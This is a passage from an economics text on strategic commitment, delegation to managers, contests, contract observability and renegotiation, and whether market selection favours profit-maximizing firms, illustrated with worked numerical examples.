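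Whether the incumbent can charge different customers different prices also matters. Gelman and Salop discuss two contract terms that affect this. If the incumbent has guaranteed every buyer any discount it gives another, it cannot match the newcomer's price for only a few customers. If it has promised to meet any competitor's offer, it must match the newcomer's lower price for any customer who reports it. The second promise is itself a commitment that can keep newcomers out.

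The newcomer may not need to produce anything. It can sell tradable coupons that entitle the holder to buy from it at the low price. In the example, a coupon to buy at 20 would be worth almost 20 to someone who would otherwise pay the incumbent 40. Gelman and Salop show that an incumbent with lower costs than the newcomer will choose to honor the coupons itself, so the newcomer makes all its money from selling them.

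The argument also applies to two established firms that each dominate one region. Each charges a high list price at home and offers a limited number of discounts in the other's region. If either offered more, the other would match the discount for everyone, and the firm that offered it would lose its sales. In this model the firms hold back only for that reason, though an outsider who saw how rarely they compete might suspect a cartel.

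Actual prices often follow a different pattern. Somogyi, Vergote and Virag, in *Price competition with capacity uncertainty*, cite ample evidence that large firms charge significantly less than small firms with limited capacity. They show that this can happen when firms do not know each other's capacity limits. The judo argument still applies to a newcomer whose limit everyone knows, but their explanation suggests that small firms are not typically in that position.

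### Holding back in a race

Firms also compete for prizes that only one can win, such as a patent or a government contract. Each firm pays for its efforts whether or not it wins. Economists call this a *contest*. In a common model, each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total effective effort.

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100. One is ahead, and each unit of its effort counts twice as much as the laggard's. If the leader spends x and the laggard spends y, the leader wins with probability 2x/(2x + y). Each firm's payoff is 100 times its probability of winning, minus what it spends.

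When the firms choose at the same time, each spends 22.2. The leader wins two times in three. Its expected payoff is 44.4, and the laggard's is 11.1.

Now suppose the laggard chooses first and the leader sees its choice. The leader's best response makes total effective effort, 2x + y, equal to the square root of 200y. The laggard's payoff is then the square root of 50y, minus y, which is highest when y is 12.5. The leader responds by cutting its effort to 18.75. The laggard's chance of winning falls from a third to a quarter, but its effort falls enough that its payoff rises to 12.5. The leader's payoff rises to 56.25.

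If the leader chooses first, its payoff is the square root of 200x, minus x, which is highest when x is 50. At that level, the laggard gains nothing by trying and drops out, so the leader wins the prize for certain and has a payoff of 50.

| Who commits first | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22.2 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| Laggard | 18.75 | 12.5 | 56.25 | 12.5 |
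| Leader | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The example follows a general result in Dixit's *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (1987). Dixit calls the player with more than an even chance of winning the favorite and the other the underdog. A favorite that can commit spends more than it would if both players chose at the same time, and an underdog that can commit spends less.

The reason is that the two sides respond in opposite ways. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, explain that a player who is ahead tries harder when the other does, while a player who is behind eases off. The laggard can therefore get the leader to do less by doing less itself, and the leader can discourage the laggard by doing more. If the leader had stayed at 22.2, the laggard would have lost about 1.7 by cutting its effort to 12.5. But the leader cuts its effort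 in response, which is worth about 3.1 to the laggard.

If the firms can also choose when to act, they show restraint. Baik and Shogren let the players settle the order of moves beforehand in *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (2008), a reprint of their 1992 comment on Dixit. Wolfgang Leininger did the same independently. The laggard prefers to go first because it gets 12.5 that way and at most 11.1 otherwise. The leader prefers to wait because it gets 56.25 that way and 50 by going first. The laggard therefore goes first, and together they spend 31.25 instead of 44.4.

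*Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) reports laboratory behavior that partly matched these predictions. Favorites who moved first spent more than in the simultaneous equilibrium, and underdogs often chose their best response. Spending as a share of the prize was also higher than in that equilibrium. These results support the prediction about the leader's aggression but do not test the laggard's restraint.

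The laggard gains from holding back only if the leader sees it do so. Morgan and Várdy prove that the gain disappears if the leader must pay anything at all to look. The leader can predict what the laggard will do, so it won't pay. The laggard then has no reason to hold back, and both firms return to 22.2. Commitment still works with a small cost of looking if the second player can see results instead of effort. For example, a long jumper has reason to find out how far the first one jumped, because luck affects the distance.

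Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, replies that commitment can keep its value if the second player can buy more or less precise information and the first player acts unpredictably. His result is for a favorite who moves first, so it does not apply to the laggard in this example.

### Races between equals

Small commitments barely change a rival's effort when the two contestants are equally strong. If effort counts equally for both, each spends 25 on a prize of 100 and has a payoff of 25. If one commits to 24 or 26 instead, the other's best response moves only from 25 to 24.99. A contestant's best response rises with its rival's effort while it is ahead and falls while it is behind, so it is flat when the two are level, and a small commitment has no first-order strategic effect.

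Larger commitments do not help either when the contest is between two equals. Possajennikov (2009), in *Commitment in symmetric contests*, proves that no commitment raises a player's payoff in standard contests of this kind, but that some commitment does when there are more than two players. With three equal firms and a prize of 100, each spends 22.2 and has a payoff of 11.1. If one of them can commit first, it does best to be more aggressive and spend 37.5. The others then cut back to 18.75 each, and its payoff rises to 12.5.

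Two equally matched players can gain from restraint if their efforts also shrink the prize. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010) study this case in *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models*. In one of their examples, from the economics of conflict, two players each divide a resource between production and fighting. Production creates a joint output, and fighting determines who takes it.

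Suppose two players each have 100 units to split between fighting and production. The output is the square root of the product of the amounts they put into production, and each player's chance of taking all of it is its share of the total units put into fighting. When they choose at the same time, each puts 50 units into fighting and 50 into production. The output is then 50, and each expects to get 25.

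If one player commits to only 40 units of fighting, the other responds with 47.7, and output rises to 56. The player who holds back wins less than half the time but gets 25.5 on average, while the other gets 30.5. As with the cafés, the player who commits to restraint gains a little and its rival gains much more.

Restraint pays in this example because a player who puts more into production makes the other's production more valuable, so the other fights less. If the prize shrank in a different way, one player's restraint might encourage the other to fight more. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi find that equally matched players usually have some reason to commit once effort affects the prize, but whether they gain by committing to fight more or less depends on how their efforts combine to reduce the prize.

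### The sign of the strategic effect

For small changes, the strategic effect in all these examples is the change in the rival's action that the commitment causes, multiplied by what each unit of that change is worth to the firm. When the first café raised its price, the rival raised his by 0.27, and each unit of that increase was worth 16.07 to the first café, so the effect was a gain of 4.3. In the quantity example, restraint led the rival to produce 2 extra units, each of which cost the firm 16, so the effect was a loss of 32.

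A rival's aggression usually hurts a firm. When it does, restraint has a positive strategic effect if the rival responds by holding back too, and a negative one if the rival becomes more aggressive. The sign depends on the slope of the rival's reaction function, and the firm's own may slope the other way. The laggard in the race gains from holding back because the leader then holds back too, even though the laggard would try harder if the leader held back.

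Fershtman and Judd describe a market in which two firms sell differentiated products, one setting its price and the other its quantity, and the owners should give their managers opposite incentives. The owner of the price-setting firm wants his manager to sell a lot, so that the other manager will cut output. The owner of the quantity-setting firm may want his manager to keep output low, so that the other manager will keep the price high. Fershtman and Judd apply the same reasoning to advertising, arguing that if a firm's advertising leads its rivals to advertise less, the owner should reward his manager for it or hire someone known to like advertising.

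A higher price is not always restraint in the sense used here. Suppose visitors to an island need both the ferry and the island's only hotel, so a higher fare also reduces the hotel's bookings. Fanti and colleagues note that with complementary products like these, the usual results for price and quantity competition swap. If the fare is p1 and the hotel's price is p2, let the ferry sell 120 − 2 × p1 − p2 trips and the hotel 120 − 2 × p2 − p1 stays, each costing 15 to provide. If both aim at profit, each charges 30 and earns 450, as the cafés did.

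The ferry's owner again gains by committing to a fare of 31.07, which earns him 452. But the hotel now responds by lowering its price, and its profit falls to 434. If both owners commit to higher prices, each earns only 436. The contract and the first owner's gain are the same as at the café, but the owners are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

The rule also assumes that a small change in one firm's conduct leads to a small change in the other's. In the judo case, a small change by the entrant can cause a large change in the incumbent's price. If the entrant limits itself to 20 units at a price of 19.90, the incumbent earns more by tolerating it and charging 40 than by matching its price. If the entrant raises its limit to 21 units at the same price, the incumbent would earn 1,560 by tolerating it and 1,594 by matching its price, so it cuts its price by half and the entrant sells nothing.

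## Whether rivals can see the commitment and trust it to last

In the basic models of delegation, the rival knows the manager's contract, the contract stays in force, and owners choose it from a narrow range, such as mixtures of profit and revenue. If any of these assumptions fails, a manager who wants something other than profit may just cost his owner money. The first assumption is doubtful because, as Koçkesen and Ok (2002) observe in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, outsiders cannot see the parties' contracts in most real transactions.

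### Contracts that rivals cannot see

In the earlier quantity example, where the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 40, an owner who set alpha at 0.625 earned 450 instead of 400 because the rival knew about the contract and cut his output from 20 to 15. If the rival does not know about the contract, he keeps producing 20, the manager produces 27.5, and the owner earns only about 344. A hidden contract cannot make the rival cut his output, so the owner only loses money by rewarding anything other than profit.

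Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, generalized this argument. He argued that hidden contracts do not change the *Nash equilibria*, the outcomes in which each player's choice is the best reply to the others' choices, if everyone knows that two conditions hold. The first is that some contract solves the ordinary problem of getting the agent to act for the owner. The second is that the owner and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

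Under these conditions, secrecy helps the two owners in the quantity example as a group, since they earn 400 each instead of the 288 they earn when both delegate openly. Secrecy would hurt the two café owners, who gained from committing to higher prices, because their profits would fall from 469 to 450.

Each owner in the quantity example would still like to publish his contract, because he would earn 450 if the other owner's contract stayed secret. Fershtman and Judd rely partly on this incentive to defend their assumption that managers know each other's contracts. They add that contracts change rarely, so managers would learn each other's incentives by competing repeatedly, even if nobody told them at the start.

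This second defense is weaker. If rivals learn from experience, an owner who runs the firm himself can also become known for producing 30 units, so he does not need a manager with different goals. Fershtman and Judd did not model repeated competition, because it raises hard problems of inference and has many equilibria.

Katz thought his two conditions typically fail. When they do, terms that an owner includes in a contract purely to motivate his agent or share risk with him may also commit the agent against rivals. Suppose an owner can get his manager to visit customers only by paying a sales bonus equivalent to an alpha of 0.9, and everyone in the trade knows this. The rival then expects the firm to produce more, even without seeing the contract. He cuts his own output to 18.7, and the first firm earns 423, before counting any benefit from the visits.

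With the rival at 18.7, the owner could earn 427 by secretly dropping the bonus if the manager's effort stayed the same. He will keep the bonus as long as the visits are worth more than 4 to him. So an internal reason for the bonus worth only slightly more than 4 can support a commitment that earns him 23.

### A visible agent with a hidden contract

Koçkesen and Ok point out that Katz's result does not cover situations where the rival sees that he is dealing with an agent, even if he cannot see the agent's contract, or where the players move in sequence instead of at the same time.

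The order of moves matters because some Nash equilibria rest on threats that nobody would carry out. If a seller believes that a buyer will refuse a high price, he asks for a low one, and the buyer never has to show whether she would have refused. This is a Nash equilibrium because each has made the best reply to the other. Economists usually rule out such outcomes by looking for a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which every player would act in his own interest at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Katz's result concerns the larger set of Nash equilibria, so it leaves open whether a hidden contract can make one of the excluded outcomes possible. In the quantity example, where firms choose at the same time, there is only one Nash equilibrium, so a hidden contract cannot make another outcome possible.

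Koçkesen and Ok illustrate this with a bargaining game like the earlier one over three units. A low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, and a high offer reverses these amounts. The responder can hire an agent, for less than $4 in total, under one of two contracts. A tough contract pays the agent for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one, while a weak contract pays the agent for accepting either. The proposer sees whether the responder has hired an agent but not which contract she chose.

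This game has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, she hires a tough agent and the proposer makes the high offer. In the other, she hires nobody, because the proposer would make a low offer to an agent too. A low offer is worth making if there is at least a one-in-five chance that the agent is weak. It brings the proposer $5 from a weak agent, while a high offer brings him $1 for certain.

Koçkesen and Ok find the second kind of equilibrium implausible. The responder can accept a low offer herself for free, so she has no reason to pay a weak agent to do it. A proposer who meets an agent should therefore infer that the agent is tough. Koçkesen and Ok think he is unlikely to see the hiring as a mistake, because people rarely hire someone without thinking about it.

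Koçkesen and Ok extend this reasoning to a large class of sequential games. Under their restrictions on what the outsider may believe, a player who can gain from hidden delegation will delegate if agents are cheap enough. They credit Katz, and Fershtman and Kalai in *Unobserved Delegation* (1997), with earlier examples of sequential games in which hidden delegation can occur, and they add a reason to expect it.

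Their result assumes that only one side can hire an agent and that nobody rewrites the contract once the game begins. Koçkesen (2007), in *Unobservable contracts as precommitments*, lets both sides sign hidden contracts. He finds that these contracts can support any Nash equilibrium outcome that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves. This prediction is much weaker because many games have several such outcomes.

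### Rivals who see imperfectly

A rival may also see a commitment only imperfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second player observes removes the advantage of moving first.

Suppose the first firm commits to an output of 20 or 30. The rival then gets a report of this choice that is wrong one time in a hundred, and produces 20 or 15. The table gives the first firm's profit first.

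| | Rival produces 20 | Rival produces 15 |
|---|---|---|
| First firm produces 20 | 400, 400 | 500, 375 |
| First firm produces 30 | 300, 200 | 450, 225 |

If reports of the first firm's output were always right, the first firm would produce 30, the rival would produce 15, and the first firm would earn 450. If reports can be wrong, the rival cannot be certain in advance that the first firm will produce 30. If it were certain, it would dismiss a report of 20 as an error and still produce 15, so the first firm could produce 20 and earn 500. The rival can correctly predict only an output of 20 with certainty. It would then dismiss a report of 30 as an error, so the first firm would gain nothing by producing 30.

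van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that this conclusion depends on ruling out equilibria in which players randomize. They show that Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium with random choices that is close to the original leader's outcome when the noise is small. In the example, the first firm produces 30 with a probability of 99 per cent. A report of 20 is then as likely to be an error as to be true, and the rival responds to it by producing 15 about half the time. The first firm earns 449 on average, almost as much as with perfect reports.

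Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, reach a similar conclusion for games with more players. Slight errors in observing commitments may eliminate some subgame perfect equilibria, but except in special cases at least one of the original outcomes remains, approximately, an equilibrium outcome.

Having to pay for information can undermine commitment as much as noise can. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, extend their result on contests to standard models of quantity and price competition. In these models, if the follower must pay even a little to observe the leader, payoffs are the same as if he could not observe the leader at all. But commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational.

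Both of these negative results assume the rival is so sure of what the firm has done that he ignores evidence or declines to pay for it. Real people may not reason this way. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested four versions of a game similar to Bagwell's in the laboratory and found no support for his prediction among experienced players.

### Contracts that the parties can rewrite

Even a rival who has read the contract may doubt that it will last. Suppose the first owner announces an alpha of 0.625, but he and his manager can secretly replace the contract before anyone produces. If the rival believes the announcement, he produces 15. The first firm's most profitable output is then 22.5, which earns 506 instead of 450. The owner and manager can share the extra 56 by switching to a contract that rewards profit alone. A rival who expects this will ignore the announcement and produce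 20, and both firms will earn 400, the same as without the announcement.

The announcement is credible if replacing the contract costs more than the parties would gain. That gain is much smaller for a less aggressive contract:

| Announced alpha | Profit if the rival believes it | Profit after a secret switch | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 412 | 413 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 423 | 427 | 4 |
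| 0.85 | 432 | 441 | 9 |
| 0.625 | 450 | 506 | 56 |

If replacing the contract costs slightly more than 9, the owner can credibly announce an alpha of 0.85 and gain 32. To gain the full 50, he needs a contract that costs much more to replace. An owner who cannot make replacement that costly may therefore do best with a moderate commitment.

A rival can have the same doubt about a commitment to restraint. The café owner who committed alone to a higher price earned 452 instead of 450. Once the rival had raised his price in response, the first owner could earn 454 by secretly telling his manager to aim at profit again.

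A public contract may affect competition even if the parties can later replace it. In *Competing Vertical Structures*, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) studied owners who announce contracts and can then secretly renegotiate them with agents who have private information about themselves. Whether the announcement affects competition depends on whether the agents' actions are strategic complements and whether one agent's actions help or harm the other owner. In their model, announcements affect competition only because the parties can renegotiate.

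### Renegotiation after the rival has moved

When the players move in sequence, the parties to a contract may also want to change it after seeing the rival's move. In the earlier bargaining game, a proposer offers a responder one or two of three units. If the responder's contract with her agent failed to deter the lower offer, both of them would gain by tearing it up. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) concludes that contracts have no strategic effect if the parties can renegotiate them without friction.

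One source of friction is that the owner may not know what the rival did. Gerratana and Koçkesen show how a contract could then survive renegotiation in this bargaining game. The agent keeps whatever he accepts, but must pay the responder two units if he accepts and half a unit if he refuses. He accepts an offer of two because he breaks even, but refuses an offer of one because accepting would lose him one unit and refusing loses him only half a unit.

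Suppose the proposer offers one unit anyway. The agent could suggest accepting it and paying the responder three quarters of a unit, which would leave both of them better off than a refusal. But the responder cannot see the offer. The agent may have received two units and be trying to avoid paying her the two he owes, so she insists on two. He would rather refuse the offer than pay that, so the original contract stands. The commitment is credible because the responder distrusts her own agent, and a proposer who understands this offers two units.

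This does not work in every game. Suppose one firm picks a technical standard, and then a second firm picks one. If both pick the first firm's standard, the first firm earns 2 and the second earns 1. If both pick the second firm's standard, the first earns 1 and the second earns 2. If they pick different standards, neither earns anything. The second firm's owner would like to commit to her own standard whatever the first firm does. To do this, she would let her agent keep the firm's earnings but have him owe her 2 if he picked her standard and at least 3 if he picked the other.

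If the first firm picks its own standard anyway, the agent will lose at least 2 under this contract. If he instead offers the owner a flat payment of 2.5 and then matches the first firm's standard, he loses only 1.5. The owner gets 2.5 instead of 2, so she accepts without needing to know what the first firm did. The first firm expects this and picks its own standard. In the bargaining game, by contrast, the agent could not afford an offer that would always satisfy the responder.

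The owner's ignorance also has to last. Gerratana and Koçkesen note that the contract would fail in the bargaining game if a court or the parties could later verify the proposer's offer. They also discuss other kinds of friction, including one in a model by Dewatripont (1988), where a firm signs a contract with a labor union and a possible entrant sees it. The firm gets private information before the union can propose a new contract, and this can be enough for the original contract to deter entry.

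### A firm that cannot keep its constitution

The owner may also commit by changing who controls the firm. Milne and Kelsey (2006), in *Imperfect Competition and Corporate Governance*, consider a firm that gives its customers a say in its decisions. Customers want low prices, so the firm produces more, and a rival that competes on quantity produces less. Up to a point, this raises the firm's profit.

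But those who control the firm after the change, like the original owner, would gain if the rival expected the firm to be more aggressive than they want it to be, so they give customers still more influence. Milne and Kelsey show that if nothing prevents further changes and the firm is not allowed to make losses, its constitution is stable only when the price has fallen to cost.

In the quantity example, suppose the customers who share control buy a fixed amount and the rival always aims at profit. The first revision raises the firm's output from 20 to 30 and its profit from 400 to 450. The second raises output to 37.5 and lowers profit to 422. After the third, output is about 43 and profit is 364, less than at the start. Further revisions move output toward 60, where the price is 40 and the firm earns nothing.

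Each revision looks beneficial to the people who make it if they assume it will be the last. A far-sighted owner may therefore refuse the first one, even though it would raise his profit if no others followed. Milne and Kelsey suggest that firms may guard against repeated revision by using different procedures for different decisions. For example, managers usually set prices and output, but mergers and takeovers require shareholders' approval. They mention two possible cases of the process, farmers who bought the firms that supplied them and General Motors, which took over the car-body maker Fisher Body in several stages. These cases fit the model but do not show that strategic delegation caused the takeovers.

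### Why owners would not simply give orders

Even if the rival can see the contract and trusts it to last, owners might not choose one that rewards sales. They might prefer the fixed orders mentioned earlier, which economists call *forcing contracts*. If both owners ordered 20 units, each would earn 400 instead of 288, and neither could gain by changing his order.

Fershtman and Judd answer that owners do not know market conditions in advance, so each wants a manager who can respond to them. Suppose the highest price anyone would pay is not 100 but equally likely to be 80 or 120, and only the managers learn which. If both owners order their managers to produce 20 units, each owner still earns 400 on average. If one owner instead lets his manager choose, the manager produces 10 units when demand is weak and 30 when it is strong, and that owner earns 500 on average.

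Once a manager has this freedom, the other owner can influence him. In the incentive equilibrium, both managers have an alpha of 0.7 and each owner earns about 332 on average. An owner who went back to a fixed order would earn at most 288. Both owners would prefer that they both use fixed orders, but neither would stick to a fixed order.

This explains why owners give managers discretion, but not why pay should depend on profit and revenue in fixed proportions. Fershtman and Judd admit they needed some restriction on contracts to make the problem tractable, because an equilibrium may not exist without one. They defend theirs by citing Holmström and Milgrom (1987), who found such linear contracts optimal in some realistic settings.

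### When contracts can support cooperation

A wider choice of contracts can reverse the prediction that delegation makes quantity-setting firms more aggressive. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed that when agents' contracts are common knowledge, every *Pareto optimal* outcome can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium of a delegation game. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. Economists call this kind of result a *folk theorem*. The paper's examples include a market with two firms that compete on quantity.

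In one such outcome of the numerical example, each owner produces 15 units and earns 450. In a simplified version of the argument, each owner writes a contract that leads his manager to produce 15 if the other firm's contract is of the same kind, and 30 otherwise. An owner who wrote a sales contract instead would face a rival producing 30 and could earn at most 225. Neither owner wants to deviate, so they cooperate without having to meet again or care about future profit. Customers, who are not players in this game, pay a monopoly price.

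*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes such delegation results as partial folk theorems and gives a broader result. If players can make commitments that depend on one another's commitments, any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what he could guarantee himself can arise in equilibrium.

The possibility of cooperation helps owners who all want to compete less aggressively, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction. Rich public contracts can support the monopoly outcome, an unequal division of the same profit or, in the more general theorem, much worse outcomes. Miller and Pazgal's result on managers' reaction functions raised the same difficulty.

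Cooperation of this kind also depends on rivals seeing the contracts and trusting them. If the other firm produced 15, an owner who secretly told his manager to maximize profit would earn 506 instead of 450. The same gain of 56 made the announcement of an alpha of 0.625 unbelievable.

### What makes a commitment credible

Three things can make a rival take a commitment seriously:

- Disclosure. Rivals need to learn the terms cheaply and reliably, and they need to learn of amendments too. Publishing the first version of a contract achieves little if the parties can change it privately. If rivals cannot see the terms, they may still be able to infer them from an obvious internal reason for the contract, or from the fact that someone paid for an agent.
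- A cost of reversal. This must exceed what the parties would gain by changing course once the rival has responded. A severance payment from the owner to the manager does not help if the two renegotiate together, because the money stays between them. The cost has to fall on them jointly.
- A third party with the right to enforce. This can be someone who collects a penalty or whose consent the parties need. He must also be hard to buy off, which is why Schelling's house buyer would bet with many people instead of one. A company that publishes a pledge, about AI or anything else, but can amend it alone and at no cost has provided only disclosure.

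## Whether market selection favours firms that aim at profit

Competition might make firms pursue profit even if no owner thought about strategy. If markets remove unprofitable firms, the goals that remain common will be those that make money, whoever chose them and for whatever reason. Economists have often defended the assumption of profit maximization in this way. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

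- Markets keep the firms that realize the highest profits and remove the others.
- Firms that aim at profit realize the highest profits.
- The survivors therefore behave as if they maximized profit, whatever their managers have in mind.

Delegation models contradict the premise that firms earn the most by aiming at profit. In the quantity example, the owner whose manager pursued sales earned 450, while the rival that aimed at profit earned 225. If the market eliminated the less profitable firm, the profit maximizer would be the one to go.

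### Alchian's weaker claim

Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) makes a weaker claim than the argument above. It argues that "maximize profit" is not a usable instruction when the future is uncertain, because each action might lead to many outcomes and the possible outcomes of different actions overlap. A manager can prefer one range of outcomes to another, but he cannot know in advance which action will earn the most.

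In Alchian's account, a firm survives if it realizes a positive profit, even if it could have earned more. It needs to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. Its motives don't matter, and it may have been lucky. To show how long luck can last, Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses his lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, so a firm's long survival does not prove that it had foresight.

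Alchian still thought that economists could predict which firms would survive. In his example, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which road it is can say where the remaining travelers will be without assuming that any of them planned the route.

Friedman went further than Alchian. According to Schaffer (1989), *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, he conjectured that profit maximization "summarises appropriately" the conditions for a firm's survival. Two firms that reward sales and earn 288 each are a problem for this conjecture, because either owner would earn less by switching to pure profit incentives. Their survival is consistent with Alchian's account, since both make a positive profit.

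### Why some departure from profit almost always pays

The delegation models of the 1980s used particular forms of demand and contract, which left open whether their results held more generally. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, argue that aiming at profit is best only in special cases.

In their model, a game has two roles, and a separate large population supplies the players for each. Every player has a true payoff, such as profit, and may also have what they call a disposition, a further concern that affects his choices. The number ε measures the disposition's strength. When ε is 0, the player cares only about his true payoff. If the disposition concerns the rival's profit, a positive ε makes him altruistic and a negative ε makes him spiteful.

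Players act on their dispositions, but their success depends on their true payoffs. Types that earn more on average become more common, which could happen because others imitate them or because they take part in a larger share of business.

Let x be the firm's action, y its rival's action and π the firm's true profit. Both actions depend on ε, because the rival knows the firm's goal and responds to it. The firm's profit is then

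f(ε) = π(x(ε), y(ε)),

and a small change in ε, starting from 0, changes profit at the rate

f′(0) = (∂π/∂x) × x′(0) + (∂π/∂y) × y′(0).

The first product is the direct effect. It is zero because a firm with an ε of 0 chooses the x that maximizes its profit, so ∂π/∂x is zero. The second product is the strategic effect, which need not be zero.

In the quantity example, let ε be a bonus for each unit the first manager sells. Both firms start at an output of 20. The bonus raises the first firm's output by 2ε/3 and lowers the rival's by ε/3. Each unit the rival gives up is worth 20 to the first firm, so f′(0) is 20/3, or about 6.67. The exact profit is

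f(ε) = 400 + 20ε/3 − 2ε²/9.

The direct cost is 4ε²/9, so making the bonus ten times smaller cuts this cost to a hundredth but the strategic gain only to about a tenth. A small enough distortion therefore raises the first firm's profit, however much a large one would reduce it.

The strategic effect is zero if the rival's action makes no difference to the firm's profit, or if the rival does not respond to a small change. The race between two equal contestants was an example of the second case, because each one's reaction function is flat when they are level. If one contestant is slightly stronger, the reaction functions slope and a small commitment again benefits a contestant who makes it. Heifetz and colleagues prove that the strategic effect is not zero for almost every combination of payoffs and dispositions.

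"What to Maximize If You Must" concludes that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's goal away from its actual payoff, some degree of distortion benefits the player. Selection therefore cannot settle on pure profit maximization, because if nearly every firm aimed at profit, firms with a small distortion in the right direction would earn more and multiply.

The theorem only rules out that all firms end up with an ε of exactly 0, so a firm can still be hurt by goals that differ from profit in the wrong direction. For example, a slight distaste for sales generally hurts a firm if a slight taste for sales would help it.

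It also relies on several assumptions:

- Players choose from a continuous range of actions and can move a little in either direction. If each firm had a capacity of 18, both profit maximizers would produce 18 and would like to produce more. A tiny sales bonus would change nothing, so selection would neither favor it nor remove it.
- The equilibrium is locally unique, meaning that no others lie arbitrarily close to it. Endlessly repeated games usually have many equilibria, and a small change in goals might then lead to any of several outcomes.
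- The initial population contains every degree of the disposition. Selection can only spread goals that some firm already has.
- Players know each other's goals.

### Which goals selection would favor

In a companion paper, *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), Heifetz and colleagues work out where selection leads in particular games. In one of them, each player's true payoff is

(A − b × other's action − own action) × own action,

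with b between −1 and 1. If the actions are outputs, A is the highest price anyone would pay minus the unit cost, and b measures how closely the two products compete. Some players overestimate A and some underestimate it. Whatever mix of types the population starts with, provided that it covers the whole range, it converges to players who all overestimate A by

b² × A / (4 + 2b − b²).

The overestimate is positive unless b is zero, when the players do not affect each other. In the quantity example, where A is 60, the overestimate approaches 12 as the products become identical and b approaches 1. Selection would then favor managers who think the highest price is 112 when it is 100. Such a manager acts like a realistic one with a bonus of 12 per unit, the same bonus that owners deliberately choose in the incentive equilibrium.

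Market selection and deliberate choice produce the same goals because in both cases each firm's goal ends up as the best reply to the other's. Both also leave firms in the same prisoner's dilemma, so selection may not raise the survivors' average profit even when it always favours the more profitable type of firm.

Dufwenberg and Güth (1997), in *Indirect Evolution Versus Strategic Delegation*, report that market selection and delegation can lead to different results. They study two firms with identical products, whose unit costs rise as they produce more. When selection determines how much sellers care about sales, they compete harder than profit maximizers would. With the cost parameter set to 1, each produces about 9 per cent more than in the ordinary duopoly, and its profit before overheads is about 7 per cent lower. But when owners choose sales incentives for their agents, output is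 the same as without delegation.

This difference comes from the contracts. In Dufwenberg and Güth's main model, the agent receives a fee for each unit sold and bears the cost of producing it. He therefore sells until the cost of another unit equals the fee, whatever his rival does or the market price is, so the contract in effect fixes his output. Offering a higher fee cannot make the rival's agent cut back, so each owner chooses the fee that leads to the most profitable output. In Fershtman and Judd's model, by contrast, managers care about the price and respond to each other, so owners have a reason to distort the managers' incentives.

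In Dufwenberg and Güth's model, if only one owner can use such a contract and the other firm maximizes profit, that owner has his agent produce more than the ordinary duopoly output. He gains because the other firm can still respond.

The comparison shows that selection does not always lead to the outcome a clever owner would choose. Owners can agree on fixed orders, or foresee that a contract will lead to a costly contest and look for a different kind of contract. In the evolutionary model nobody plans, so the outcome depends on which goals happen to exist and how well the firms with those goals do.

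### Surviving by hurting rivals more

Heifetz and colleagues assume that a type spreads when it earns more than other types on average. Schaffer considers a firm that lowers its own profit but lowers its competitors' profits further. The firm is less likely to survive than if it had maximized profit, but more likely to survive than its competitors are. Schaffer calls this behavior spiteful and shows that it can make firms that do not maximize profit the best survivors when firms have market power.

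Suppose the two firms in the quantity example each produce 20 units and earn 400. If the first firm produces 21 and the rival does not react, the price falls from 60 to 59. The first firm's profit then falls by 1, to 399, and the rival's falls by 20, to 380.

This kind of spite does not require a commitment that the rival can see, because a lower price hurts the rival whether or not it knows why the price fell.

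If the two firms' survival depends only on which earns more, we can work out where this leads. When the outputs are q1 and q2, the first firm's lead in profit is

(q1 − q2)(60 − q1 − q2),

which is highest when q1 is 30, whatever the rival produces. If both firms produce 30, the price equals the unit cost of 40 and neither makes a profit. Either could earn 225 by cutting its output to 15, but the other would then earn 450 and win.

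This market has only two firms, and neither maximizes its profit. Yet the price equals cost, as it would under perfect competition, so one cannot infer from the low price that competition has selected profit maximizers.

### Absolute and relative profit

The table compares four departures from profit maximization, using the earlier quantity and café examples. The rival aims at profit in each case, and in the two hidden cases he keeps his original output or price.

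| Departure from profit maximization | Firm's profit | Change from before | Compared with its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output: sales incentives that the rival can see | 450 | 50 more | 225 ahead |
| Output: one extra unit, hidden from the rival | 399 | 1 less | 19 ahead |
| Price: restraint that the rival can see | 452 | 2 more | 14 behind |
| Price: a cut from 30 to 29, hidden from the rival | 448 | 2 less | 13 ahead |

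A firm that visibly commits to aggression in the quantity game raises its own profit and earns more than its rival, so it survives whether selection depends on absolute or relative profit. Restraint in the price game also raises the firm's profit, but it raises the rival's by more. A restrained firm's survival therefore depends on whether it must reach a certain level of profit or earn more than its rival.

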